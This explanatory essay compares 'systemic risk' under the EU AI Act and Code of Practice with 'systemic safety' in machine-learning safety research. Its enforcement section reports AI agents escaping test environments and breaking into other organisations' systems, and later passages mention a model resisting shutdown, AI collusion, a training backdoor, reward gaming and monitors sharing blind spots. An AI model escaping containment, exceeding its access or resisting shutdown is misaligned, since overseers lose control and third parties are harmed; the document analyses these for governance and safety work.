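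The provider then analyses the nature and sources of the risk. Discriminatory bias is one of the listed propensities, and the number of business users is one of the listed sources. The risk also grows as more employers use the model, because an applicant rejected by one may face the same model at the next. The harm would be hard to undo if thousands of people never learned why they didn't get a job.

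In the last step, the company decides whether the risk is systemic. This risk would probably meet the conditions on market impact and spread, so the decision depends on whether it is specific to high-impact capabilities. On the level reading, a company could rule the risk out if older models treated applicants just as badly. That would be harder if only the most advanced models could conduct whole interviews and infer an applicant's age or health from small clues, because the leading model would then add something new to the risk.

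If the company identifies discrimination as a systemic risk, it has to analyse the risk, set acceptance criteria and reduce it where necessary, just as it would for cyber offence. If it rules discrimination out, it still has to describe in its Model Report how it searched for risks to fundamental rights, and the AI Office can then question the result. A signatory therefore has to look for such risks, but whether it must act on them depends largely on its own judgement of which risks are specific to frontier models.

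### The dispute over the mandatory list

The first draft of the Code, from November 2024, included large-scale discrimination among the risks that signatories would have to treat as systemic. By the third draft, from March 2025, it was on a separate list of further risks to consider. The final text has the same four mandatory risks as the third draft, along with the search in Measure 2.1(1).

The argument for keeping discrimination on the mandatory list is that Article 3(65) mentions fundamental rights and recital 110 mentions discriminatory content. A company also has less reason to look hard for a risk when finding it would create more work. Harmful manipulation covers some damage to fundamental rights and democracy, but an unfair ranking of job applicants doesn't involve trying to manipulate anyone.

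In *EU AI Act*, its comments on the first draft, Hugging Face, which runs a widely used platform for sharing AI models, warned that work on the listed categories could leave too few resources for risks better supported by recent evidence. It also feared that companies would handle those risks badly if they looked only at the model and not at the context in which people use it. For example, a model that is harmless when it drafts job advertisements may discriminate when it ranks the replies.

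In a statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the chairs and vice-chairs who led the drafting interpreted the Act's definition of systemic risk as centring on risks specific to the most advanced capabilities. They had drafted the chapter on the assumption that only about 5 to 15 providers would have these duties, and they urged the Commission to state clearly that the duties apply only to risks specific to the frontier. They did not defend the four risks individually, though Appendix 1 says the selection also took international approaches into account.

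On the level reading, the drafters had a good reason not to make assessing discrimination mandatory, since less capable models can discriminate too. Discrimination may still be a systemic risk in some cases, and the final text allows a company to find that it is. The drafters' reason also depends on the level reading being correct, which no court has yet settled.

### Beyond the model itself

The chapter applies to models, not to AI systems, the products that companies build with them. But signatories recognise in one of its recitals that they should consider, as far as they can reasonably foresee, the system's architecture, the other software that a model may work with and the computing power available when it runs. Testing a model alone would miss what other software lets it do. For example, a model that can only write text might describe how to attack a network, but it might carry out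 the attack if it had software that let it run commands.

Signatories must also keep monitoring the model after release. They can collect feedback from users, offer rewards to people who find flaws, or search online forums and known malware for signs of misuse. A company that runs its own products on the model must monitor it there too. Signatories must also give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model, including a version with the fewest safety protections. This requirement doesn't apply if the model is similarly safe to or safer than one that has already met the Code's conditions. Signatories may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and normally they cannot delay publication of the evaluators' findings for more than 30 business days.

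Measure 8.3 of the chapter requires signatories to promote a healthy risk culture. Samwald and colleagues suggest several signs of one, such as staff being able to challenge decisions about systemic risk, anonymous surveys showing that staff feel comfortable raising concerns, and managers acting on internal reports. Another sign is that the company does not retaliate against anyone who gives the authorities information about systemic risk with good reason to believe it is true. Another measure in the same commitment covers the division of responsibilities. A large company can satisfy it partly by having an executive who monitors systemic risk and does not also run research or product development.

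The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) links these measures to best practice in other safety-critical industries. A safety researcher would recognise the concern, since pressure on inspectors contributed to the Boeing 737 MAX's problems. But culture is harder to verify than a test result, because a company can send every employee its whistleblower policy once a year and still have managers who ignore bad news. The measure also covers only the signatory's own staff, so it does not address the safety culture of a hospital or power company that uses the model.

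### Enforcement up to December 2026

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, obtain access to models for evaluation, and order providers to correct problems or reduce risks, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). It can also fine a provider up to 15 million euros or 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of 100 million euros could be fined up to 15 percent of it. For models already on the market when the rules started to apply in August 2025, enforcement begins in 2027, according to SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025).

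A September 2026 copy of the Commission's list of signatories has 21 companies and organisations that signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta is not on the list. A provider that does not sign the Code still has the duties in Article 55 and must show the Commission that it has other adequate means of meeting them. Companies without a systemic-risk model can also sign, so the list does not show which companies have one.

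The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55. The office also opened a whistleblower channel, which the Code's chairs had called for a year earlier.

Later requests concerned incidents during safety testing. In July, OpenAI models that were supposed to stay in a closed test environment reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* reports that Anthropic then reviewed more than 140,000 of its own test runs and found three cases in which its Claude models had gained access to other organisations' systems. The Commission asked both companies about these incidents in October and sent more questions in early November.

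*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission wanted to know how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, confirmed that both companies had reported incidents. But in ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), she said the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that the companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing. A duty to report is of limited use in such cases, because a company cannot report an incident it has not noticed.

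It is also unclear whether the Act covers incidents like these. Hardwareluxx reports that experts doubt it, because the Act generally exempts research and testing before a product reaches the market. A Commission official said the Act does apply, at least where a model escapes from its test environment and affects the EU market. Article 55 partly supports this view, because it requires providers to assess risks that stem from a model's development. The argument would be weaker for a model that never went on the market, because the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes those still in research.

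Some observers doubt that the AI Office has enough staff to check what companies tell it. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the organisation Pour Demain that found the office's projected staffing inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. Uuk reports that Pour Demain and other groups later wrote to EU leaders that the most demanding duties depend on the providers' own declarations. They asked the EU to build the capacity to verify those declarations, including claims about computing power and test results.

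The Commission was planning to open formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic in December 2026 or January 2027, according to unnamed people cited in Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*. They said the incidents could amount to a failure of risk assessment during internal research. A Commission spokesperson said only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies.

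## What does "systemic safety" mean in machine learning safety research?

Systemic safety research uses machine learning to make the environment in which AI systems operate less dangerous. The AI Act mostly does not regulate that environment. Article 55, for example, places no duty on a hospital whose outdated software lets criminal hackers in. A systemic safety researcher would try to build a tool that finds and repairs the flaws in that software before hackers exploit them.

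### Four areas of safety research

Hendrycks and colleagues define machine learning safety research as work that aims to make the adoption of machine learning more beneficial, with an emphasis on long-term risks and rare, extreme events. They divide it into robustness, monitoring, alignment and systemic safety.

Robustness research helps systems withstand unusual situations and deliberate attacks. A self-driving car has to recognise a stop sign that is tilted, half hidden or made of LEDs, but should ignore one that a traffic officer holds upside down. Monitoring research helps people notice hazards, including hidden ones. For example, an attacker could tamper with a face recognition system during training so that it opens the door to anyone who wears a particular piece of jewellery. The system would otherwise behave normally, so ordinary tests would probably miss the flaw.

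Alignment researchers try to give systems goals that match what people want. Hendrycks and colleagues mention a program that learned to play a boat-racing game by maximising its score. It scored highly by going the wrong way, catching fire and crashing into other boats, instead of finishing the race.

Systemic safety deals with harm that a model could cause even if it did well in all three respects. For example, a hacker could take over the computer it runs on, or a minister could misread its output during a crisis.

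The areas overlap. For example, an anomaly detector, a program that flags anything unusual, is a monitoring tool, but it can also spot suspicious activity in a computer network. Hendrycks and colleagues compare the four areas to slices of Swiss cheese, a picture they call highly simplified. Each slice has holes, but a hazard causes harm only if it gets through all the slices.

### Why work on the surroundings?

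AI systems run on ordinary computers, exchange data with ordinary software and take instructions from people in organisations. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, they are more likely to fail or be misdirected if this wider context is insecure or turbulent. Safety researchers should therefore help to make the context safer, as well as the model itself.

Careful testing of a model doesn't make a system safe if the software around the model is insecure. For example, if the program that passes commands to a warehouse robot has a security flaw, an attacker can steer the robot without finding any weakness in its model.

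Hendrycks and colleagues use nuclear weapons in the Cold War as an example of a technology in a turbulent context. The weapons were dependable, in that they would do what their builders intended, but they became especially unsafe because misunderstandings and political tension led to several close calls. Better decisions by political and military leaders could have made those moments less dangerous, whereas a more reliable warhead would not have.

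The example is good evidence that a reliable technology can be unsafe in the wrong hands or at the wrong time. It is weaker evidence that researchers should build tools to improve leaders' decisions, because a computer forecast would have helped the president in 1962 only if it had been accurate and timely and he had believed it.

Security engineers and diplomats already work on such problems, so the argument also needs a reason for machine learning researchers to work on them. Hendrycks and colleagues expected machine learning to change how cyberattacks work, and at the time they saw very little research on using deep learning (the training of large neural networks) for defence.

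### From "external" to "systemic"

In the first version of their paper, posted on 28 September 2021, Hendrycks and colleagues called the fourth area "external safety" and described its aim as reducing risks to how people handle machine learning systems. By the fifth version, posted on 16 June 2022, they had renamed it "systemic safety" and described the aim as reducing "deployment hazards", the dangers in the setting where people put a system to use. The abstract on the paper's web page uses the term "systemic hazards" instead.

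The last change of wording was not made everywhere. The final PDF still has "deployment hazards", and the Center for AI Safety's publications page, *AI Safety Research*, still had it in October 2026.

These descriptions differ slightly in scope. Suppose a developer cuts its testing short because a rival is about to release a similar model. "External" fits well enough, because the pressure comes from outside the model. "Deployment hazard" fits badly, because the damage happens before anyone uses the model. "Systemic hazard" fits best, because it includes the management and safety culture of the company that builds the model.

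The newest abstract also describes alignment as reducing "inherent model hazards", while the 2021 version described it as "steering ML systems". Alignment now covers dangers in the model, and systemic safety covers dangers around it. Hendrycks and Mazeika based their 2022 analysis on the same distinction.

### Systemic hazards and indirect causes

Hendrycks and Mazeika wrote their guide for researchers who want to reduce existential risks (x-risks), which could permanently curtail humanity's long-term potential. They distinguish inherent hazards, such as the toxic tanks in the chemical plant described earlier, from systemic hazards, such as the plant's careless management. They apply the distinction to AI by listing factors that affect safety indirectly, such as the size of a company's safety team, how well informed its leaders are, and the cost of adding safety features.

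The cost of safety features is an example of an indirect factor. If a monitoring program doubles the cost of running a model, a company under pressure may leave the program off. If a researcher makes the program ten times cheaper, more companies will probably use it, even though the researcher hasn't fixed any particular fault.

Hendrycks and Mazeika object to the demand that all safety work reduce risk directly, because it assumes simple chains of cause and effect, an assumption they warn against. They argue that in complex systems it is more useful to ask how various factors contributed.

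This is a fair defence of indirect work, but such work is hard to evaluate. Nobody can rerun the past five years of a company's history with a larger safety team to see whether an accident would still have happened, whereas an engineer who has fixed a known fault can try to trigger it again.

### The risk equation at a waterworks

Hendrycks and Mazeika use their formula, in which risk depends on hazard, exposure and vulnerability, to compare the four research areas. An invented waterworks, where an AI model controls the pumps and attackers try to send it false commands, shows what each area could contribute:

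| Research area | Factor it reduces | Example at the waterworks |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness | Vulnerability | The model rejects commands designed to fool it |
| Monitoring | Exposure | Staff notice the model behaving oddly and switch to manual control |
| Alignment | Hazards inherent in the model | The model does not run the pumps dangerously hard to meet a target |
| Systemic safety | All three | Better network security, and fewer people with a reason to attack |

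Suppose there are 40 serious attacks a year. A quarter of them reach the control software, and a fifth of those cause a pump failure:

40 × 0.25 × 0.2 = 2 failures a year

Researchers then supply a program that detects intruders and halves the share of attacks that reach the control software. A second program repairs flaws in that software and halves the share of those attacks that succeed:

40 × 0.125 × 0.1 = 0.5 failures a year

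The risk has fallen by three-quarters without any change to the AI model. If rival states also agreed not to attack each other's water supplies, and this halved the number of attacks, the figure would drop to 0.25.

The arithmetic is less exact than it looks. Hendrycks and Mazeika call the equation "notional", and a change in one factor can alter another. For instance, attackers facing better defences might try more often. If they made 80 attempts a year instead of 40, the waterworks would have one failure a year with both programs in place, and a third of the improvement would be lost. The example also counts all failures equally, although contaminated drinking water is much worse than an hour of low pressure. Hendrycks and Mazeika include severity in the hazard.

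The equation does not separate systemic safety from the other areas either. A model that rejects false commands and a program that repairs the software around it both reduce vulnerability. The equation does not record whether the researcher changed the model or its surroundings.

### Malicious use

Hendrycks and Mazeika widen the term by counting malicious applications of AI among the risks that systemic safety should reduce. In the original argument, the purpose was to protect AI systems from surroundings that could make them fail or behave in unintended ways. But when a criminal uses a chatbot to write malicious software, the chatbot is doing what its user wants. The research then aims to protect the victim, which might be a hospital that uses no AI at all.

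The wider meaning has a precedent in the work of Hendrycks and colleagues, who worried that machine learning would let people without specialised skills carry out cyberattacks, including on power grids. But they introduced the whole area as a way to keep AI systems from failing. Hendrycks and Mazeika later made malicious use a target in its own right.

Systemic safety and monitoring both address misuse, which monitoring research tries to detect. The Code of Practice also covers some misuse, since it requires signatories to assess the risk that their models enable cyberattacks. A provider might respond to that risk by training its model to refuse certain requests, while a systemic safety researcher would strengthen the systems that attackers might target.

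Hendrycks and Mazeika extend the reasoning to AI weapons. They argue that better cyberdefence makes attacks less rewarding, that fewer attacks lead to less conflict between states, and that less conflict reduces demand for weapons. Each step is plausible, but the argument fails if any one of them is wrong, and other causes of conflict may matter far more. Hendrycks and Mazeika accept that none of their research areas would decisively solve the problem.

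### Cyberdefence

Cyberdefence is the most concrete part of the programme. Hendrycks and Mazeika give three reasons to work on it. Companies need secure computers to stop thieves from copying dangerous models. Hackers could take control of AI systems already in use. And large automated attacks on infrastructure could bring powerful states into conflict.

In 2022, Hendrycks and Mazeika rated twelve safety problems on importance, neglectedness and tractability, meaning how much progress extra resources would bring. Cyberdefence got the top rating for neglectedness and was the only problem to get the top rating for tractability. It got two out of three for importance, while most of the other problems got three. They described the ratings as rough estimates.

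The proposed tools include programs that detect intruders, spot disguised malicious software, or predict an attacker's next move. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest judging such predictions by how early the warning comes, what share of warnings are correct (precision), what share of attacks they catch (recall), and how well the program explains its predictions.

A detector with high recall also needs a low false alarm rate, because harmless events far outnumber attacks. Suppose a company's network handles a million events a day, of which ten belong to an attack. A detector that catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags one in a thousand harmless events would produce about 1,000 false alarms a day, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred would be real. Staff who check a thousand harmless events every day may soon stop looking carefully, a problem known as alarm fatigue. If the detector wrongly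 flagged one in 100,000 harmless events instead, there would be about ten false alarms a day, and nearly half of all alarms would be real.

Many defensive tools can also help attackers. A program that finds security flaws helps whoever runs it, and even a published patch can reveal a flaw to people who want to attack computers that don't have the patch yet. Hendrycks and colleagues thought that attack and defence might become less closely linked in future, so that better methods of attack would help defenders less. They recommended techniques that are "clearly defensive". Hendrycks and Mazeika give threat detectors as an example of suitable work, and automated penetration testers, which break into a network to expose its weaknesses, as an example of what to avoid.

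This rule is hard to apply consistently. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves propose using machine learning to find vulnerabilities in code and to generate unexpected inputs that make programs fail, and attackers could use both techniques.

*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (October 2026) raises a different difficulty, using a mathematical model in which attackers and defenders both use AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with some independence. It separates reversible incidents from systemic, irreversible ones, using "systemic" in its financial sense. In the model, defenders who use AI to detect and respond to attacks can manage reversible incidents but do not reduce irreversible ones. To reduce those, they have to use AI for prevention, such as by finding and removing openings in advance or setting hard limits on what a system can do. Attackers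 in the model keep the advantage in the worst cases, even if defenders gain it in ordinary ones.

These results are theorems that depend on their assumptions, not measurements of real attacks. But if they hold outside the model, the advice to favour threat detectors would favour the tools that are safest to publish but do the least against the worst attacks. Searching for openings in advance would do more, and it is closer to what a penetration tester does. A researcher could reduce this conflict between safe publication and effectiveness by giving such tools only to the software's owners at first, though that would limit who benefits.

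The same model also covers defenders who use many AI monitors built on one underlying model. Such monitors share a blind spot. A standard formula from statistics shows why adding more of them helps so little. Suppose each monitor estimates how suspicious an event is, with a random error whose variance (a measure of its typical size) is 1, and that the errors of any two monitors have a correlation of r. If N monitors pool their estimates, then:

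Variance of the average error = r + (1 − r) / N

If the errors of ten monitors are unrelated, r is 0 and the variance falls to 0.1. If r is 0.5, the variance is 0.55 with ten monitors and just over 0.5 with a thousand. A company would do better to buy a few monitors built on different models than hundreds of copies of the same one.

Support for defensive work now extends beyond the researchers who named the field. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists among its priorities AI tools that favour defenders and faster repair of vulnerabilities, including those in critical infrastructure. It also calls for harder tests of AI's offensive abilities. These tests help check whether defences are keeping up, but running them requires building attacks.

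### Forecasting and advice for institutions

The second line of work aims to improve how well people form beliefs and judge evidence, which researchers call epistemics. Hendrycks and colleagues want machine learning to help political leaders and military command centres in fast-moving situations. Some tools would forecast events such as wars or epidemics, and others would suggest questions and options that an official had overlooked.

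A forecaster gives a probability that something will happen within the next few months or years. Machine learning systems might do this well because they can combine far more information than a person can read. Researchers can test such a system quickly by asking it about past events and giving it only information that was available beforehand. They must strictly exclude later information, because a model that has read about an election's result can recall it instead of predicting it.

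They also need a way to score the answers. One common method, the Brier score, squares the difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event occurred, 0 if it did not). Lower scores are better, and a system that answers "50 percent" every time scores 0.25. Suppose a system gives ten events a 90 percent chance each, and nine of them occur. It scores 0.01 for each of the nine and 0.81 for the other, an average of 0.09. A second system that gives all ten a 100 percent chance scores 0 for nine of them and 1 for the tenth, an average of 0.1. Both systems rated every event as likely, but the first has the better score because its stated probability matched how often the events occurred.

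A forecasting system that is accurate on average may be unreliable in the situations that matter most. Elections and disease outbreaks happen often enough to provide hundreds of test questions, but nuclear crises do not. A system could predict elections very well and still be badly wrong about how a government will react when it believes an attack has begun.

Even an accurate forecast can do harm. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that people may rely too much on forecasting tools or take more risks because of them. For example, a minister told that the chance of war is only 3 percent might approve a naval exercise she would otherwise have cancelled, even though the forecast may not have accounted for that exercise.

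Tools that give advice avoid some of these problems because they do not have to reduce a situation to one number. Such a tool could show officials similar cases and how often they ended badly, and list the people a decision would affect. Hendrycks and Mazeika add that it could point out inconsistencies in a leader's thinking. Advisory tools are much harder to score, though, because there is no agreement on what a government should have considered.

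Hendrycks and Mazeika call this line of work "tentative". They worry mainly that forecasting world events well requires broad knowledge and strong reasoning, which would also make a system better at many other things, including dangerous ones. They call such side effects capabilities externalities. They ask researchers to measure how much a method improves both safety and general ability, and to prefer methods that improve only safety.

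One way to test whether a forecasting system contributes to safety would be to compare it with an ordinary model of the same general ability. If the new system is better calibrated, meaning that events it gives a 70 percent chance happen closer to 70 percent of the time, the researchers have probably contributed to safety. If it forecasts better only because it is more capable overall, general AI progress would have brought the same benefit.

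The Center for AI Safety follows a similar rule and does not pursue research that improves safety by improving a model's general capabilities. The only technical paper labelled "Forecasting" on its page dates from June 2022. The lack of later papers may reflect this rule or a change of interests, and other organisations may have continued the work.

### Cooperation

Hendrycks and colleagues mentioned cooperation only as a research area that might emerge, but Hendrycks and Mazeika made it the third line of work within systemic safety. This work aims to make failures of cooperation less common and less severe, both between people and AI systems and among AI systems.

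They are particularly concerned with poor equilibria. An equilibrium is a situation in which nobody can do better by changing their own behaviour alone, and it is poor if everyone would be better off in a different one. Take two power companies whose AI agents decide what to do with spare electricity during a shortage. The figures are each company's losses in millions of euros:

| | B shares | B hoards |
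|---|---|---|
| **A shares** | A loses 1, B loses 1 | A loses 8, B loses 2 |
| **A hoards** | A loses 2, B loses 8 | A loses 5, B loses 5 |

If both agents hoard and only one switches to sharing, its loss rises from 5 million to 8 million. Both therefore keep hoarding, although each company would lose only 1 million if both shared. If both already share, neither gains by hoarding.

With these figures, sharing is the better choice for an agent only if it thinks the other is more than 75 percent likely to share. Hendrycks and Mazeika suggest a reputation system, which could raise that estimate. If each agent could see that the other had kept its last fifty agreements, both might be confident enough to share, even if neither had become more generous.

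Cooperation between AI agents can be bad for people. For example, two agents that set prices for competing shops could cooperate to keep prices high. Hendrycks and Mazeika hope that cooperative systems will help to restrain AI systems that seek power, but they also list collusion among AIs as a danger. Whether cooperation makes people safer depends on the agents' goals, and therefore on alignment. The Singapore Consensus calls for ways to monitor groups of agents after release so that people can detect and stop coordinated misuse.

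Hendrycks and Mazeika gave cooperation the highest rating for importance and the lowest for tractability. Cyberdefence is easier to test, because an engineer can check whether a repaired program still has the flaw. A researcher can show that agents cooperate in a simulated shortage, but it is much less clear how they would behave in a real one, with unfamiliar partners and much more at stake.

### Can software repair an institution?

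Many systemic hazards are social, and technical tools may not affect them much. For example, an intruder detector may not help a hospital that has no one to act on its warnings. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that techno-solutionism, the belief that technology can solve such problems, has limitations, and they consider policy and governance work integral to safety. They focus on technical projects because they expect most of their readers to be technical researchers.

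This division of labour is reasonable, because a specialist in neural networks may do more good by building a better intrusion detector than by giving advice on management. However, none of the three lines of work deals directly with safety culture, even though Hendrycks and Mazeika quote the view that it is "the most important to fix if we want to prevent future accidents".

Some technical work could affect institutions indirectly. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that tools for auditing AI companies, which would help regulators, could become part of systemic safety. Hendrycks and Mazeika think good safety research can change a field's habits by making safety a normal subject to work on. Both ideas are plausible, but an auditing tool helps only if a regulator has the power and staff to use it.

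*Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) takes the criticism further. (AUC, or "area under the curve", is a common measure of how well a program sorts cases into two groups.) It treats organisational and social practices in the development and use of AI as hazards in themselves, and recommends designing systems so that they have no dangerous points. At a hospital, this might mean never connecting the ventilators to the AI system, which could be the most effective measure available and involves no machine learning.

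*Unsafe at any AUC* also calls the Swiss cheese model outdated, because it assumes that failures are random. Suppose a company tests each AI model before release and monitors it afterwards, and each safeguard misses one problem in ten. If the misses are independent, only one problem in a hundred gets past both. But if the same budget cut weakens both safeguards, they may miss the same problems, and as many as one in ten could get past both.

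This objection is sound against the picture but weaker against the programme as a whole, because Hendrycks and Mazeika describe safety as a property that emerges from many interacting parts. They can still be criticised for how they apply this view, since most of the research they propose adds another tool to the system and leaves its basic design alone.

### Where does systemic safety end?

Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that their account of systemic safety is not exhaustive. Because it includes malicious use and indirect causes, it is hard to say what falls outside it. A better translation program could prevent misunderstandings between diplomats, and a better weather model could help a government prepare for a drought that might otherwise lead to unrest. On a generous reading, both make AI safer by making the world less turbulent. A company could therefore use the label to present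 ordinary product development as safety research.

Hendrycks and Mazeika partly guard against this by asking researchers to consider how important, neglected and tractable a problem is, and to avoid work that mainly increases general capabilities. The translation program would probably fail on both counts, because many companies already work on translation and progress in it tends to come with better language models generally. The weather model is harder to rule out, since it might have no use beyond the weather.

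"X-Risk Analysis for AI Research" also includes a questionnaire for researchers to complete about their own papers. They describe how the work could bring dangers closer, and a future scenario in which it could prevent a sudden, large loss of life. A researcher who cannot think of a convincing scenario has reason to doubt that the work would help prevent such a loss. But researchers are assessing their own work, and those who need to justify a grant can usually think of a scenario.

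These checks help identify research worth doing, but they do not determine whether it is systemic. Work on making a model honest could pass all of them and still belong to alignment. The closest thing to a boundary is whether the researcher aims to change the model or its surroundings, and even that is unclear when the surroundings are other AI models, as in research on cooperation.

A loose boundary may do little harm in a research field, since a scientist whose project falls between monitoring and systemic safety can pursue it under either name. The boundary matters more when a government uses the phrase for a funding programme, because officials then have to decide which applications qualify.

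## Which risks fall under one meaning, both or neither?

Some risks fall under both meanings, such as the theft of a leading model or its use to develop a biological weapon. Others concern only systemic safety, such as competition that leads AI companies to cut testing short. A biased hiring model used by thousands of employers fits neither meaning well. A company can therefore meet all of the Act's requirements while the conditions surrounding its models become more dangerous, and those conditions can also improve without any model losing its legal classification as a systemic risk.

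### Five points of comparison

| | Systemic risk in the AI Act | Systemic safety in research |
|---|---|---|
| **What kind of thing it is** | A legal category of risk, which lawmakers also use to classify models | A research aim |
| **Where the danger starts** | In the capabilities of the most advanced models | In the organisations, software and social pressures around a model |
| **Which way harm runs** | From the model to the market and society | From the surroundings to the model, and from there back to people |
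| **Who must act** | The provider, which the Commission can fine | Nobody has to, but researchers can choose to |
| **What counts as success** | The provider has reduced the risks to an acceptable level and can justify its decision to the AI Office | Hazards, exposure or vulnerability have actually fallen |

The first row compares a risk with research that tries to reduce risk. Systemic risk is better compared with systemic hazards, which are dangers that come from a model's surroundings, and systemic safety with the duties in Article 55.

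The starting points of the two meanings also overlap. Hendrycks and Mazeika include malicious use in systemic safety, and the danger from a malicious user comes partly from the model's capabilities. Under the EU rules, signatories of the Code consider human oversight and the vulnerability of the environment when they judge a risk.

A risk can also fall under both meanings. For example, a company might skip a week of testing to keep up with a rival, and its model might then harm patients by giving hospitals wrong advice about drug doses. The Act mainly concerns the harm caused by the model, while a systemic safety researcher would start with the competitive pressure that led the company to skip testing.

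The Act is part of a model's surroundings. Hendrycks and Mazeika list rules and regulations among the systemic factors because they can give companies a reason to behave more safely. By that standard, the lawmakers who passed the Act were trying to improve systemic safety, although they used "systemic" in a different sense.

Success is easier to document under the Act than in systemic safety research, because a provider can show the AI Office its test results and reasoning. A researcher who wants to show that hospitals have become harder to attack needs data from many hospitals, and the number of attacks may have changed for other reasons.

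### The two tests

A risk falls under the legal meaning if it involves a general-purpose model with systemic risk and the model's provider must treat the risk as systemic or otherwise guard against it. It falls under the research meaning if a substantial part of it comes from the people, organisations or software around a model, or from someone who misuses the model. The research test is easier to meet because few risks depend on a model alone.

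### A biological weapon

A leading language model could guide someone with little training through making a dangerous virus. Biological risk falls under one of the four risks that signatories of the Code must always assess, so a provider that has signed it cannot argue that this risk isn't systemic.

The case also passes the research test, but only because Hendrycks and Mazeika widened the field to include malicious use.

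The provider might remove certain virology papers from the training data or train the model to refuse such requests. A systemic safety researcher might instead write a program that helps DNA synthesis companies recognise dangerous sequences. The program would work equally well against someone who had used a textbook or a specialised biology model such as ESM3, which probably falls outside the Act's category.

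A similar case without a malicious user could fall under the Act alone. If a leading model resisted being shut down because of goals it had acquired in training, its provider would have to treat this as loss of control, another of the Code's four risks. Hendrycks and Mazeika would call such goals an inherent hazard and assign them to alignment research rather than systemic safety.

### Stolen weights

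A thief who copies a model's weights (its parameters) can run the model without the provider's filters or retrain it so it no longer refuses dangerous requests.

Model theft is not one of the Code's four risks, but it could make several of them worse. Article 55 therefore requires the provider to protect both the model and the machines that hold it. Hendrycks and Mazeika class model theft as an operational risk, one that concerns an organisation's ability to run an AI system safely. They use "threat" for a hazard with intent to exploit a vulnerability, such as a thief.

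Complying with the law and following the research involve much the same work here. Hendrycks and Mazeika take several design principles from other industries, including least privilege, which means giving people and programs only the access they need, and separation of duties, which means that nobody can misuse a system alone. A company that requires two employees to approve any copying of the weights applies the second principle and also helps to meet its legal duty.

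Article 55 and systemic safety research differ in whom they protect. Article 55 does not apply to a hospital's own model for reading X-rays, although someone who broke in and altered the model could harm patients. A tool from systemic safety research for protecting stored models would be as useful to the hospital as to a leading AI company.

### A small hiring model

Suppose a small company sells a model that only ranks job applications, and thousands of employers use it. The model wrongly rejects one qualified applicant in five.

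Take a woman who is qualified for ten jobs and applies for all of them. If each employer made its own independent mistakes at that rate, the chance that all ten would wrongly reject her would be:

0.2^10 ≈ 0.0000001

If ten employers make independent decisions and each wrongly rejects one in five qualified applicants, the chance that all ten reject a particular qualified applicant is about one in ten million. If all ten use the same model, with the same error rate, and it judges her the same way each time, the chance is one in five. Qualified applicants face an average of two wrongful rejections out of ten in both situations, but the shared model concentrates the rejections on the same people, who may then find no job at all.

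Hacker and colleagues would call this a single-model systemic risk, in which one widely adopted model makes the same errors in many places at once. One of their criteria is that the collective harm exceeds the sum of the individual harms. Shutting a group of qualified people out of an entire profession is a fair example of such harm.

The Act's systemic-risk category doesn't cover this model because it performs a single task and so isn't general-purpose. The Commission couldn't designate it as a systemic risk even if many employers used it.

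The Act can treat harm from recruitment software as serious without treating it as systemic, because other parts of the Act deal with this software. According to the law firm A&O Shearman, the Commission's draft guidance on serious incidents uses discriminatory recruitment as an example of an infringement that can be reportable if it significantly interferes with fundamental rights on a large scale. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* states that national authorities enforce the rules for most AI systems whose makers did not also develop the underlying general-purpose model.

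The research test gives a less clear result. Employers' dependence on one supplier fits the definition of a systemic hazard because it comes from the market around the model. But the bias is in the model itself. Hendrycks and Mazeika are also mainly concerned with threats to humanity's long-term potential, and none of the three lines of work they propose (cyberdefence, better judgement in institutions and cooperation) deals with discrimination. In practice the case falls outside both meanings, although it closely resembles the common shock that economists describe.

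### A tool that repairs open-source software

Suppose a charity uses an AI tool to find security flaws in free software that banks, hospitals and power companies all rely on, and sends its maintainers a tested fix for each one. This is clearly systemic safety work, because it makes the environment in which AI systems operate less vulnerable.

The tool does not create a separate systemic risk under the Act just by repairing software. If it runs on a leading model, that model is already classified as posing systemic risk because of its capabilities, and using it for repairs does not change that. The provider must also treat the skill the charity relies on as a source of risk, since criminals could use it too.

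The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face led to some repairs of this kind. OpenAI's agents had exploited flaws in Artifactory, a program that stores and distributes software packages. Its maker, JFrog, then worked with OpenAI on the findings. Willison (2026) reports on his blog that JFrog's release notes for a new version credited OpenAI with finding eight flaws. Companies that install the update should be safer, but those that delay may be less safe than before, because attackers can learn about the flaws from the repairs.

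A provider's efforts to reduce systemic risk can also hinder defenders. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how the company's staff first tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models. The providers' filters blocked the requests, which contained real attack commands. The staff instead ran GLM-5.2, a model with downloadable weights, on their own machines.

Filters like these are a normal way to reduce the risk of cyber offence, and Hugging Face does not argue for removing them. It advises defenders to prepare for an attack by choosing and testing a model they can run themselves. Providers could also approve security teams in advance for less restricted access, though a small organisation might not think to apply in time.

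### Competitive pressure

Suppose three companies each plan eight weeks of safety testing before they release a new model. One moves its release four weeks earlier, and the other two halve their testing to keep up. The models haven't changed, but each is now more likely to reach the market with a dangerous flaw.

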